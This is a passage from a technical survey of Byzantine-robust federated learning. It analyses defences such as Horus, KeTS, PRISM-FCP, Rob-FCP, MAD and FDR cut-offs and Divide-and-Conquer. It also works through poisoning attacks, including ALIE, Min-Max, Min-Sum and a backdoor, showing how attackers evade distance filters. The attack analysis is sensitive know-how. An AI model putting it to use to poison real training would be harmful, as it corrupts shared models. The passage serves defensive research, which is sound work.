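Here σ²/b is the variance of a gradient from a batch of b examples, K is the number of clients selected in the round, ε is the malicious fraction, and ε′ is a positive constant chosen for the analysis. Malicious clients must make up less than a quarter of the selection even if the server selects all of them. If clients use all their data at every step, the first term in the brackets disappears and E × κ² remains. An earlier analysis, *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020), likewise found that larger batches reduce the error only until the part due to heterogeneity remains. It adds that most earlier results, including those for Krum and ByzantineSGD, assume κ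 = 0.

Fewer local steps would keep honest updates closer together, but clients would have to communicate more often for the same amount of training. Each attacker would also submit updates more often, which would offset part of the server's gain from the smaller radius.

### Comparing something more stable

In *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that servers should not compare raw updates across clients whose data differ, because detectors based on distance or clustering are brittle there and often flag honest clients. Their method, Horus, trains only a small add-on to selected layers of each client's model. The add-on changes a layer's weights by the product B × A of two narrow matrices, where A acts on the layer's inputs and B produces its outputs.

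In tests with ten clients, Zhang and colleagues found that A varied less than B under heterogeneity and attack. Horus therefore scores clients by A's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix acts in each of its main directions. Differences in B between honest clients no longer cause false alarms, but a malicious client can send an honest A with a poisoned B and get an ordinary score. Only Horus's aggregation step, which gives less weight to updates that disagree with the overall direction, can then limit the damage.

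In *KeTS*, Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) instead compare each client's update with its previous one. An honest client with unusual data sends updates that are far from the others' in every round, but much of this deviation stays the same, so it cancels out in the comparison. The server adds the distance between the client's two latest updates to one minus their cosine. A high total lowers the client's trust score, and a negative cosine sets it to zero.

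Gangwal and colleagues tested six attacks that aim to degrade the whole model. They report that KeTS beat the best competing defence by an average of more than 24% on handwritten digits and 14% on images of clothing. However, these attacks changed direction from round to round. An attacker who sent the same harmful update every time would look perfectly consistent to KeTS. ByzantineSGD accumulates constant deviations, so it is weaker against attacks that change direction.

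### Sending only part of the model

PRISM-FCP tries to reduce the training error by having clients exchange only some of the parameters. Lari, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience in Online Federated Learning*, analysed this partial sharing, which earlier work had introduced to save bandwidth. In each round, a selected client does the following:

1. It receives M of the shared model's D parameters and keeps its own values for the rest.
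2. It takes a training step using a new example.
3. It sends M parameters to the server, chosen at random.

The server averages what it receives, using the shared model's old value wherever a client did not send a parameter.

Suppose a malicious client adds independent random noise with variance v to every parameter it sends. The expected squared length of the noise is D × v with full sharing and M × v with partial sharing. In the synthetic experiments, D = 50, M = 15 and v = 0.1, so partial sharing reduces it from 5 to 1.5 whenever a client attacks.

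This reduction assumes that the noise does not depend on which parameters the client sends. But a client must know which parameters it sends, so a malicious one could multiply its noise by √(D/M), about 1.8 here, and restore the original squared length. Lari and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the selection to future work.

Partial sharing also doesn't make attackers stand out more. The honest contributions shrink along with the noise, and each parameter a malicious client sends is as noisy as before. If two clients choose their 15 parameters independently, they have only 4.5 in common on average, so the server has few parameters on which to compare them.

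For the same reason, a smaller M does not guarantee a better final model. The server receives less false information but also less correction from honest clients. Lari and colleagues prove the M/D factor for the noise added in each round. They explicitly do not claim that the final error falls by the same factor, or at all.

The step size involves a similar trade-off. Without an attack, smaller steps give a lower final error because they average out the noise in the data. But the attackers' noise does not shrink with the honest clients' step size, and honest clients that take very small steps are slow to correct it. Lari and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that the best step size under attack is therefore neither very small nor very large. They also proved that the model is right on average if the attackers' noise has a mean of zero, whereas a constant push in one direction would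 shift the average.

### Results with partial sharing

The synthetic experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with 10 selected per round. The table gives the mean squared error after training, in decibels, where −10 dB is 0.1 and −20 dB is 0.01. The interval widths are for malicious clients that also reported errors of zero after training. All methods used the same histogram filter.

| Attack during training | Training method | Parameters sent | Error (dB) | Interval width |
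|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Averaging | 100% | −9.8 | 2.04 |
| Random noise | Averaging | 20% | −13.6 | 1.62 |
| Random noise | Coordinate-wise median | 100% | −23.5 | 0.44 |
| Random noise | Coordinate-wise median | 20% | −23.8 | 0.50 |
| ALIE | Averaging | 100% | −20.0 | 0.43 |
| ALIE | Averaging | 20% | −18.8 | 0.51 |

In a separate comparison with 30% of the parameters shared, the intervals were 1.76 wide, about 14% narrower than with full sharing. Lari and colleagues also give an error of −13.6 dB for that setting. Their more detailed results list −13.59 dB for 20% and −12.38 dB for 40%, so the error at 30% was probably slightly worse than −13.6 dB.

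Partial sharing more than halved the error of plain averaging under random noise. Sending all parameters and replacing the average with the coordinate-wise median reduced that error by a factor of more than 20. Adding partial sharing to the median lowered the error slightly further but widened the intervals. If the server can receive whole updates, the median is the better way to keep the training error small against this attack.

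The result reversed under ALIE, an attack that keeps false updates within the normal variation of honest ones. The error was about 30% higher with partial sharing than with full sharing. The M/D result covers only independent random noise, so this does not contradict it. Lari and colleagues say that full sharing may be preferable under this attack when bandwidth is not a constraint.

Partial sharing did better against 40 malicious clients that reversed and slightly enlarged their updates. Plain averaging diverged when clients shared all their parameters but reached −17.7 dB when they shared 20%, close to the −18.0 dB that the median reached with full sharing. Partial sharing also helped slightly in a neural network with 210,945 parameters, trained to predict the release years of songs. Under random noise, the intervals were 27.6 years wide when clients sent 30% of the parameters and 28.9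 when they sent all of them, compared with 26.1 without an attack.

These gains help the separation guarantee only if they make r_b small enough. The reported errors cannot include the noise in the data, whose variance averages −18 dB, because the median's error is lower than that. Suppose the errors measure the squared difference from the ideal predictions, and each client's own copy is as accurate as the figures suggest. For the mid-range client described earlier, the tighter bound then gives a training term of about 1.2 for full-sharing averaging under random noise, 0.77 for partial sharing and 0.25 for the median. Linking requires r_b below 0.47 even when the attackers' histograms are as far away as possible, so only the median leaves room for the other two terms.

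The filter often works when the guarantee does not apply, so we should check whether better training helped it in practice. The earlier counts of missed attackers from Lari and colleagues' superconductor experiments were averages over four levels of sharing, two of which appear separately below. Sending 20 parameters instead of all 81 narrowed the intervals from about 74 to 65 kelvins, which suggests a lower training error.

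| Bins | Attackers missed, 20 parameters sent | Attackers missed, all 81 sent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.70 | 5.43 |
| 50 | 2.30 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Detection did not improve with partial sharing. The filter missed slightly more attackers at every number of bins, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The theory guarantees a wider margin only if the attackers' histograms stay the same. Here the attackers added noise to their true errors, so better training changed their histograms as well as those of the honest clients.

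## Deciding how many clients to remove

Even with a perfect ranking, the server has to decide how many of the highest-scoring clients to remove. If there are B attackers and the server removes B̂ clients, B − B̂ attackers stay when B̂ is too small, and B̂ − B honest clients are removed when it is too large. When B̂ equals B but the ranking is imperfect, the server removes one honest client for every attacker it misses, so the two error counts that Lari and colleagues report for PRISM-FCP are always equal.

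Knowing B for the whole population isn't enough if the server samples clients each round. With 20 attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round, a round includes two attackers on average. A server that always removes two clients removes the right number in only 32% of rounds, too few in another 32% and too many in 36%. A wrong value of B can also distort the ranking, because B determines how many distances are counted in Krum and in the nearest- and farthest-neighbour scores.

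### The cost of a wrong number

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied how a wrong B̂ affects robust aggregation in the worst case. They say a rule tolerates B̂ attackers if its result is close to the average update of every group of K − B̂ clients, since any such group might be the honest one. "Close" means the squared distance is at most a fixed multiple of the average squared spread within the group.

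If B̂ is too small, attackers can make the error arbitrarily large. The trimmed mean, for example, deletes the B̂ highest and B̂ lowest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. With 100 clients and B̂ = 10, suppose 89 honest clients send 0 and 11 attackers send 1,000. One of the attackers' values remains among the 80 averaged, so the result is 12.5. If the attackers send a million instead, the result is 12,500.

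If B̂ is at least B, the multiple cannot be smaller than

B̂/(K − B − B̂),

and Chen and colleagues prove that one rule, Krum applied after each update has been mixed with its nearest neighbours, stays within 84 times this limit. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the limit is 0.33 for B̂ = 20 and 1 for B̂ = 40. With no attackers at all, it is 0.25 and 0.67.

A rule that tolerates attackers can introduce error even when nobody attacks. Suppose 80 honest clients send 0 and another 20, also honest, send 1. A rule that tolerates 20 attackers has to return 0, because the 80 clients agree exactly and might be the whole honest group. The true average is 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04, which is a quarter of the variance of all 100 values (0.16).

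The same factor appears in their bounds on the error of the trained model. These are worst cases, and the loss disappears if honest clients all send the same vector. But they give a reason to set B̂ somewhat too high rather than too low, and not to set it near half of the clients as a precaution.

### Cut-offs computed from the scores

The server can avoid choosing a number by removing every client whose score exceeds a cut-off computed from the scores. The table compares four rules for 100 clients, assuming honest scores follow a normal distribution. In the last two columns, 20 of the clients are attackers who all have the same very high score.

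| Rule | Honest removed, no attack | Honest removed, 20 attackers | Attackers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Median + 2.5 scaled deviations | 0.6 | 0.006 | 20 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 50 | 0 | 20 |

The second rule uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). The server finds the median score, computes each score's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. The server removes clients whose scores exceed the median by more than 2.5 times this scaled MAD.

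Lari and colleagues use this rule in PRISM-FCP when B is unknown. In their synthetic experiments, it found all 20 attackers and also removed about one honest client on average.

Attackers make the rule more lenient because their scores raise both medians. Without attackers, the cut-off is 2.5 honest standard deviations above the honest mean. Twenty attackers with very high scores raise it to 3.8, and 40 raise it to 8.2. If honest scores were normally distributed, a cut-off of 3.8 would remove an honest client in only one run in 160. Lari and colleagues removed about one per run, so their honest scores must have had a longer upper tail, probably because some clients had noisier data than others.

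The three-sigma rule replaces the medians with the mean and the standard deviation. If the server knew these two values for honest clients, and their scores were normally distributed, each honest score would exceed the cut-off with probability 0.00135. With 80 honest clients, the server would wrongly remove about 0.11 clients per round, or 108 over 1,000 rounds. This does little harm if a removed client can return in the next round. If removal is permanent and the rounds are independent, the server will have removed about 59 of the 80 after 1,000 rounds.

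In practice, the server computes the mean and standard deviation from all the scores, including the attackers'. If a fraction p of the clients share the same very high score, they lie only √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 20% this is 2, so the three-sigma rule removes none of them, however high their score is. The rule can remove them only if they make up less than a tenth of the clients. With ten clients, no score can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the rule never removes anyone.

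*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with an adjustable cut-off of λ standard deviations above the mean. In tests with 40% of clients malicious and λ between 0.5 and 3, 0.5 worked best. The formula above helps explain this result. If four of ten clients are attackers and have the same very high score, they lie about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so any larger λ misses them.

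When there are no attackers, the low cut-off flags many honest clients, because 31% of normally distributed scores are more than half a standard deviation above the mean. Han and colleagues prove that a cut-off λ standard deviations above the mean flags an honest client with probability at most e^(−λ²/2)/(λ√(2π)). The bound is 0.15% for λ = 3, but 70% for λ = 0.5, the value they chose.

The server can also use the mean itself as the cut-off. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) train a neural network on a public dataset to compress and reconstruct ordinary updates. They treat a high reconstruction error as suspicious, and in each round the server removes every client whose error is above the average.

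Removing every client whose error is above the average removes someone even when all clients are honest, unless all the errors are equal. If the errors are symmetric around their mean, this rule removes about half of the clients. Attackers with large errors raise the average, so fewer honest clients are removed, but attackers with moderate errors don't raise it enough to spare them all. If 20 of 100 clients have errors five honest standard deviations above the honest mean, the cut-off is one standard deviation above that mean, and the rule also removes about 13 of the 80 honest clients.

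Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot learn the cut-off in advance, since the server computes it only after receiving all the updates, but colluding attackers can raise the cut-off without knowing it. If one of the 20 attackers raises its error to 1,000 standard deviations, the average, which serves as the cut-off, rises to about 11 and the server keeps the other 19. A median-based cut-off avoids this weakness, because one extreme score moves the median no more than any other high score does.

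Li, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *LoMar*, also assume that the server does not know the number of attackers. They score each client by the ratio between the estimated density of updates around it and the density around its nearest neighbours, with high scores for clients in unusually sparse places. They choose the cut-off by analysing the false-alarm rate. The server still has to choose the number of neighbours, and they suggest at most 40% of the number of clients. If the number of neighbours is smaller than the number of other attackers, attackers who send identical updates have only each other as neighbours and get an unremarkable score of 1.

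### Filtering only when an attack seems likely

Han and colleagues object that most defences change the result in every round, although attacks are probably rare. In their experiments, Multi-Krum averages five of ten updates, so it discards at least four honest updates when there is one attacker and five when there are none. To discard fewer honest updates, they run their filter only after a quicker check finds something suspicious.

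The check measures the cosine similarity between each client's current model and both the client's previous model and the last shared model. If any similarity is below a threshold, the server runs the filter. Otherwise it averages all the clients' models. With four attackers among ten clients and a threshold of 0.5, the check was right about whether a round contained an attack at least 93% of the time.

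If false alarms triggered the filter in 7% of attack-free rounds, then with λ = 0.5 it would remove about 0.2 honest clients per round on average, compared with about three if it ran every round. In the experiments, this defence kept accuracy under attack much closer to the attack-free level than the other defences did.

The drawback is that the server does not look for attackers whose changes are too small to trigger the check. To lower a cosine from 1 to 0.5, a client would have to add a perpendicular vector 1.7 times as long as the parameters the server compares. Han and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the defence, and suggest clipping the models or using a more robust reference against those who do.

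### Estimating the number of attackers

Kang and colleagues' Rob-FCP estimates the number of attackers from the histograms of prediction errors. The server starts with a guess at K_b, the number of honest clients, such as half of all clients, and ranks the clients by their nearest-neighbour scores. It then fits a multivariate normal distribution to the clients presumed honest. For every possible number of honest clients z, it computes the average log-density of the z lowest-scoring clients minus that of the others. The z with the largest difference becomes the new estimate of K_b, and the server can repeat the procedure with that estimate.

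Suppose seven honest clients are at −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and three attackers are at 20. The server initially guesses that five clients are honest, so it fits a normal distribution to the clients from −2 to 2, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. It then compares the average log-likelihood of the clients it would keep with that of the clients it would remove. The difference is about 60 if it keeps five clients, 99 if it keeps seven and 87 if it keeps eight. Keeping seven gives the largest difference, so the server correctly estimates that seven clients are honest.

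This calculation follows the procedure that Kang and colleagues describe in words, but their formula fits a new distribution for every z, which changes the answer. The three clients nearest the centre have a variance of only 0.67, which makes all the others look very distant. The difference is then 131 for three clients and 49.5 for seven, so the server would remove four honest clients.

Keeping the first fit avoids that problem but has another. If the attackers are at 20, 20 and 40, the difference is 199 for seven clients and 377 for nine, because the average distance of the removed clients is largest when only the most remote one is removed. The server concludes that there is one attacker and keeps the other two. (These examples are not in the paper.)

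Kang and colleagues report that their estimates were close to the true number in experiments on five datasets. In two of their three attacks, all attackers reported the same extreme error, so no attacker was much farther away than the rest.

Their precision theorem assumes that honest histograms are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Let g be the initial guess, with B < g ≤ K_b, and let d_min be the distance from μ to the nearest malicious histogram. The probability that the estimate is exactly right is at least

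1 − [((3g − B − 2)/(g − B))² + 2(K + K_b)c] × Tr(Σ)/d_min².

Here Tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of the bins, and c is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest, so c is at least 1.

With K = 100, B = 20 and N = 1,000 held-out examples per client, Tr(Σ)/d_min² is 1/N = 0.001 if honest errors spread evenly over 100 bins and each attacker puts all its errors in one bin. With a perfect initial guess of 80, the first term in the brackets is 13.2. The second is 360 if c = 1, the best possible value. The guarantee is therefore 1 − 0.373, or about 63%. An initial guess of 50 lowers it only to 62%, because the second term is much larger than the first. A guarantee of 95% would need about 7,500 examples per client.

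Even the 63% depends on an assumption that histograms violate. The theorem requires Σ to be positive definite, which means that the histogram has some variance in every direction. But the entries of a histogram always add up to 1, so their sum has no variance. For a single error with bin probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the covariance matrix is

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 1 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
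| Bin 2 | −0.15 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Bin 3 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

Each row of the matrix adds up to zero, so the matrix has no inverse. Using more examples divides every entry by N, so the rows still add up to zero. The normal density in the estimator requires the inverse, so the server cannot compute that density.

Dropping one bin makes the matrix invertible and loses no information, because the other entries determine the missing one. Without bin 3, the two-by-two matrix has a determinant of 0.03. But with 100 evenly filled bins, dropping one raises c to 100, so the second term becomes 36,000 and the bound falls far below zero. Rotating the coordinates so that one axis lies along the direction with no variance, then dropping that axis, keeps c at 1. Uneven bins raise c again, and the guarantee disappears once c exceeds about 2.7.

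The server also has to estimate Σ, and z histograms can vary in at most z − 1 directions. With 100 bins, it would need at least 100 clients on the honest side for the estimate to be invertible, which would leave no clients to remove. It therefore has to use fewer bins or add a little variance in every direction.

A deeper problem is that the theorem seems to need further conditions, such as a limit on how much the attackers' distances differ. Its bound approaches 1 as d_min grows, but in the line examples, both the refitted version and the version with a fixed distribution still give the wrong answer when all the attackers move ten times farther away.

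### Limiting the share of honest clients among those removed

A server may not need to know the exact number of attackers if it can tolerate a few mistaken removals. The false discovery proportion is the share of removed clients that are honest, and the false discovery rate is its expected value. Controlling this rate at 10% would mean that about nine in ten removals are correct on average.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, designed a test of this kind for networks without a central server, in which each machine tests its neighbours. A server could treat its clients in the same way. The test compares gradients during training:

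1. The machines train for a while with an existing robust method, so that the honest ones have nearly the same parameters.
2. Each machine randomly splits a set of n examples, which it has not used for training, into two halves. It computes a gradient on each half and sends both.
3. The receiver combines the gradients from the first halves into a robust estimate of the honest mean, m.
4. It gives each neighbour the score S = (g₁ − m)ᵀΩ(g₂ − m), where g₁ and g₂ are the neighbour's two gradients and Ω is a scaling matrix computed from the first halves only.
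5. It finds the smallest positive cut-off r for which the number of scores at or below −r, divided by the number at or above r, is at most the target α. It removes every neighbour with a score of at least r.

An honest neighbour's noise is independent between the two halves, so its two deviations are about as likely to point in opposite directions as in the same one. Honest neighbours' scores are therefore roughly symmetric around zero. An attacker whose gradients are off in the same direction in both halves gets a large positive score.

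The receiver can use this symmetry to estimate how many honest clients it would remove by mistake. About as many honest scores should be below −r as above r, and few attackers should score below −r, so the number of scores below −r estimates the number of honest scores above r. The negative scores provide an empirical null distribution, which describes how honest scores vary using the data instead of a formula. *False Discovery Rate Control via Data Splitting* (2020) used the same idea to select relevant features in statistical models without computing p-values. Because each score is a single number, the symmetry does not depend on how many parameters the model has.

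Suppose 20 of 100 clients are attackers with very high scores, and α = 0.1. As the server lowers r, it can allow two scores below −r but not a third, unless many honest scores are also above r. By symmetry, about three honest clients have scores above r at that point. The server removes all 20 attackers and about three honest clients, so the false discovery proportion is around 12%, slightly above the target.

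With no attackers, the rule removes every client whose score exceeds the absolute value of the most negative score. The score with the largest absolute value is positive half of the time, so the server removes at least one honest client in half of the tests. Every removal is a mistake in this case, so the false discovery rate is about 50% instead of 10%. The server still loses few clients, about one per test on average.

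Zhang and colleagues prove three results about the test:

- With high probability, it removes every attacker.
- If there are enough attackers, the false discovery proportion is at most α times a factor that approaches 1.
- If there are few attackers, the number of honest machines removed is at most about 2(log m)³ in a network of m machines.

These bounds are informative only for large networks and datasets. The probability of missing an attacker includes a term of at least B/√n, which is 0.63 for B = 20 attackers and n = 1,000 examples per machine. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take 160,000 examples per machine. The value of 2(log m)³ is about 195 for m = 100 machines, which is more than the number of machines in the network, and about 1,560 for 10,000 machines.

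If the test removes all the attackers and the remaining honest machines can still reach one another, they can go back to ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues prove that training then converges at the same rate as without attackers, whereas robust aggregation usually leaves a permanent error. The machines run the test only once, so an attacker who behaves honestly until then stays in the network.

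The proofs assume that all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution. If they don't, the test, like ByzantineSGD, may remove honest machines whose data are unusual. The attackers' deviations must also be larger than the noise from honest machines.

Zhang and colleagues model an attacker as a machine whose data come from a different distribution, so both of its gradients have the same bias. An attacker who can send anything could add a vector to one gradient and subtract it from the other. Its score would then be strongly negative, and the test would never remove it. The negative score would also increase the estimated number of mistakes, which raises the cut-off and helps other attackers avoid removal.

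## Malicious updates that stay within the honest spread

All the cut-offs in the last section work only if malicious clients score worse than honest ones. Attackers who know this can keep their updates at least as close to the honest average as honest updates are. The margin γ is then negative, and a server that judges clients by distance can't remove the attackers without removing honest clients too. But staying close also limits the harm, because an update near the honest average can't shift the overall average much in one round.

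### How far accepted updates can move the average

Let h be the average of the honest updates in one round. Suppose the server accepts all K clients, and each malicious update v_j lies within a distance ρ of h. The honest deviations from h add up to zero, so the average of all K updates is

h + (1/K) × Σ(v_j − h),

where the sum covers only the malicious clients. It has B terms of length at most ρ, so the attackers move the average by at most (B/K)ρ. They reach this limit if they all send the same vector at distance ρ. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the limit is 0.2ρ. If the server has wrongly removed 20 honest clients, the attackers make up 20 of the remaining 80 and the limit rises to 0.25ρ, with h now the average of the honest clients that are left.

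This limit applies to one round. If the attackers push in the same direction every round, their shifts can add up to as much as T(B/K)ρ after T rounds. Honest noise changes direction between rounds and partly cancels, so its total grows only with √T. The attackers' shift stops accumulating only if the honest gradients come to offset it, and training then settles where the average honest gradient has a length of up to (B/K)ρ instead of zero.

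Limiting distance also limits any single parameter only weakly. In the earlier example with a million parameters, honest updates lie at a distance of about 1 from their reference point. An update equal to h except for an error of 1 in one parameter would pass the same test, although that error is 1,000 times the standard deviation of honest updates in that parameter. Twenty such updates among 100 shift the parameter's average by 0.2, while the honest noise in that average is about 0.0001.

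### A Little Is Enough

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) examines how far attackers can shift every parameter at once without a defence detecting it. The paper assumes that honest values of each parameter follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In its attack, known as ALIE, all malicious clients send μ + zσ for every parameter, where z is determined by the number of clients.

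The attackers try to make their value the median. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, they need 31 honest clients with values above theirs to form a majority of 51. The other 49 of the 80 honest clients, or 61.25%, then have values below theirs. A normal distribution has 61.25% of its values below μ + 0.286σ, so z is about 0.29.

This calculation follows *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) and *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024). The February 2019 version of Baruch and colleagues' paper divides by all 100 clients instead of the 80 honest ones, which gives z ≈ 0.50. Only about 25 honest clients would lie beyond that value, about six fewer than the attack needs.

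With z = 0.286, the attackers bias the average by 0.2 × 0.286σ ≈ 0.057σ per round. Noise from the 80 honest clients has a standard deviation of √80/100 × σ ≈ 0.089σ in the average. The table shows how the bias and noise accumulate over rounds, in units of σ.

| Rounds | Accumulated bias | Accumulated honest noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 0.89 |

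The bias is larger from the third round on, and it affects every parameter. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises earlier attacks, including ALIE, for coordinating malicious clients within a round but not between rounds. That criticism doesn't fit ALIE well, because ALIE adds a positive multiple of σ to each parameter every round, so its shift never changes sign.

### Why the malicious vectors score better

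If an honest update is typically at distance 1 from the mean, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2, because each has its own noise. A malicious update has a shift of 0.286 but no noise of its own, so its squared distance from an honest update is about 1 + 0.286² ≈ 1.08. Every honest update is therefore closer to the malicious updates than to other honest ones. In the earlier example with a million parameters, the malicious update was slightly farther away than the honest ones because the attacker had added its shift to an ordinary noisy update.

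Krum scores a client by adding up the squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours, and a lower score is better. A malicious client's neighbours are the 19 other attackers, whose identical updates are at distance zero, and 59 honest clients, so its score is about 64. An honest client's neighbours are the 20 attackers and 58 honest clients, and its score is about 138. Sending identical updates lowers the attackers' scores, but a lone malicious update of this kind would still score about 84, far better than any honest one. The scores based on nearest neighbours, farthest neighbours and distance to the median all rank the malicious clients ahead of the honest ones, so a server that removes the 20 worst-scoring clients removes 20 honest ones.

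Robust rules can therefore give the attackers more influence than plain averaging does. The table shows how far ALIE moves each parameter under these assumptions, for 20 attackers among 100 clients. (These figures are not from the papers.)

| Rule | Shift per round, in units of σ |
|---|---|
| Average of all clients | 0.06 |
| Remove the 20 worst scores, average the rest | 0.07 |
| Trimmed mean, without the 20 highest and 20 lowest values | 0.10 |
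| Trimmed mean of the 60 values nearest the median | 0.26 |
| Median | 0.29 |
| Krum | 0.29 |

The median is still much safer than the average against large errors. Even if the 20 attackers sent infinitely large values, the median would move by only about 0.32σ. ALIE moves it nearly that far with updates that look honest.

### How ALIE performed in experiments

Baruch and colleagues trained a ten-class image classifier on 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious, and shifted every parameter in the malicious updates by 1σ. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. Under attack, plain averaging lost 28% of that accuracy, the trimmed mean 45% and Krum 66%. Bulyan, which selects updates by running Krum repeatedly and then takes their trimmed mean, lost 52%. With only 5% of clients malicious, Krum still lost 33%.

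The order is as the table above would suggest, but the shift was much larger than the attack's reasoning allows. For ten attackers among 51 clients, the calculation above gives z ≈ 0.28, but the experiment used z = 1. It therefore shows that these defences failed against shifts of 1σ, but not how much damage the smaller shift would do. *FedSECA* (2024) also uses a larger shift, slightly above 1σ, and reports that the value calculated from the number of clients was ineffective in a small federation.

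Much smaller changes were enough for a backdoor. In another test, 24% of the clients were malicious and kept every parameter within 0.2σ of the honest mean. They trained the image classifier to give one particular label to any image with a bright square in the corner. The backdoor worked on 95% of such images with Krum, 84% with Bulyan and 81% with the trimmed mean. Plain averaging diluted it, and it worked on only 7%. But averaging did not stop the backdoor on a digit recognition task with a larger shift, where it worked every time.

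None of this contradicts the proofs for the defences. Krum's guarantee requires honest noise to be small, and in the published version of *A Little Is Enough*, the attack requires high enough variance between honest clients. In NeurIPS's reviews of the paper (2019), one reviewer asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their working hypotheses. However, the experiments suggest that real training often doesn't meet those hypotheses.

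Since the permitted shift is a multiple of σ, anything that reduces honest noise also reduces the harm. Momentum with β = 0.9 shrinks σ to 0.23 of its value, so the bias takes a few dozen rounds to overtake the noise instead of three. Noise added for privacy has the opposite effect. Attackers can also exploit a defence's use of past rounds. Özfatura and colleagues studied centred clipping, which limits how far each client's momentum may be from the previous round's result. They designed an attack around that result, which the server broadcasts to every client, and report that the attack lowered accuracy by up to 33% for centred clipping and other robust rules.

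### Attacks limited by honest distances

ALIE chooses its shift from the number of clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, instead let the honest updates determine how far a malicious one may go. They study two constraints on a malicious update m:

- **Min-Max:** the largest distance from m to any honest update is no greater than the largest distance between two honest updates.
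- **Min-Sum:** the sum of squared distances from m to the honest updates is no greater than the largest such sum for an honest update.

The attacker fixes a direction and goes as far in it as the constraint allows. To find the worst-case harm, we can express Min-Sum in terms of ρ. For any vector m, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates g_i is

Σ‖m − g_i‖² = K_b‖m − h‖² + Σ‖g_i − h‖².

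The last term is the same for every m. Min-Sum therefore means exactly that m is no farther from the honest average than the farthest honest client is, and the attackers move a plain average by at most B/K times that client's distance. (This step is not in the paper.)

One honest client with unusual data can thus let attackers send updates far from the average in any direction. Suppose nine honest clients send 0 and one sends 10, so the average is 1. Min-Sum then allows two attackers to send −8, which is as far from the average as 10 is, even though no honest client sends a value below 0. This lowers the average of the 12 updates to −0.5. Min-Max would allow only values from 0 to 10, so it is the stricter constraint in this example, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as stricter.

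The tests used the same kind of image task, with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and similar data at every client. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points when the attackers could see the honest updates. Only the attackers in the last column knew the server's rule, and they optimised their attack against it.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | ALIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored attack |
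|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

Hiding the honest updates from the attackers helped little. Against Bulyan, for example, Min-Sum still lowered accuracy by 41.1 points, because attackers can estimate honest updates from their own clean data. Selecting ten of the 50 clients at random each round helped more, reducing the accuracy loss from Min-Max under the trimmed mean from 41.6 to 9.4 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute such reductions to rounds in which few attackers take part.

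On one task, classifying shopping records, the ALIE attack raised the accuracy of a model trained with Krum from 62.1% to 77.9%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think the small added noise acted as regularisation, which makes a model less likely to fit quirks of its training data. Another likely reason is that Krum normally returns a single client's noisy update, while an ALIE update is close to the average of many clients' updates.

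Attackers have more room when clients' data differ more. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tested handwriting from 3,400 people, each a separate client, with 60 selected per round. Min-Max reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy from 86.6% to about 7%. The same attack barely reduced Krum's accuracy, because the honest updates were so far apart that the malicious updates could be far from them too, and Krum discarded the malicious updates.

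### Looking for a shared direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr conclude that distance filters are insufficient and propose Divide-and-Conquer (DnC). The server takes a random subset of the parameters and finds the direction in which the clients' updates vary most. It scores each client by its squared distance from the average along that direction and removes the clients with the highest scores. It repeats this for other random subsets, then averages the updates from clients that it never removed.

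This can work where distances fail, because a shift shared by many attackers stands out from honest noise, which points in a different direction for each client. Suppose the noise is independent in every parameter, there are far more parameters than clients, and the attackers send identical updates. The main direction of variation then separates attackers from honest clients if z exceeds about 1/√B, a threshold derived for this example and not taken from the paper. For 20 attackers, the threshold is 0.22, which is below ALIE's z of 0.29. DnC would therefore remove the attackers, even though every distance score in the example ranks them as the most trustworthy clients. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark study of attacks and defences, calls ALIE updates indistinguishable from legitimate ones, which is too strong if the server can use such directions.

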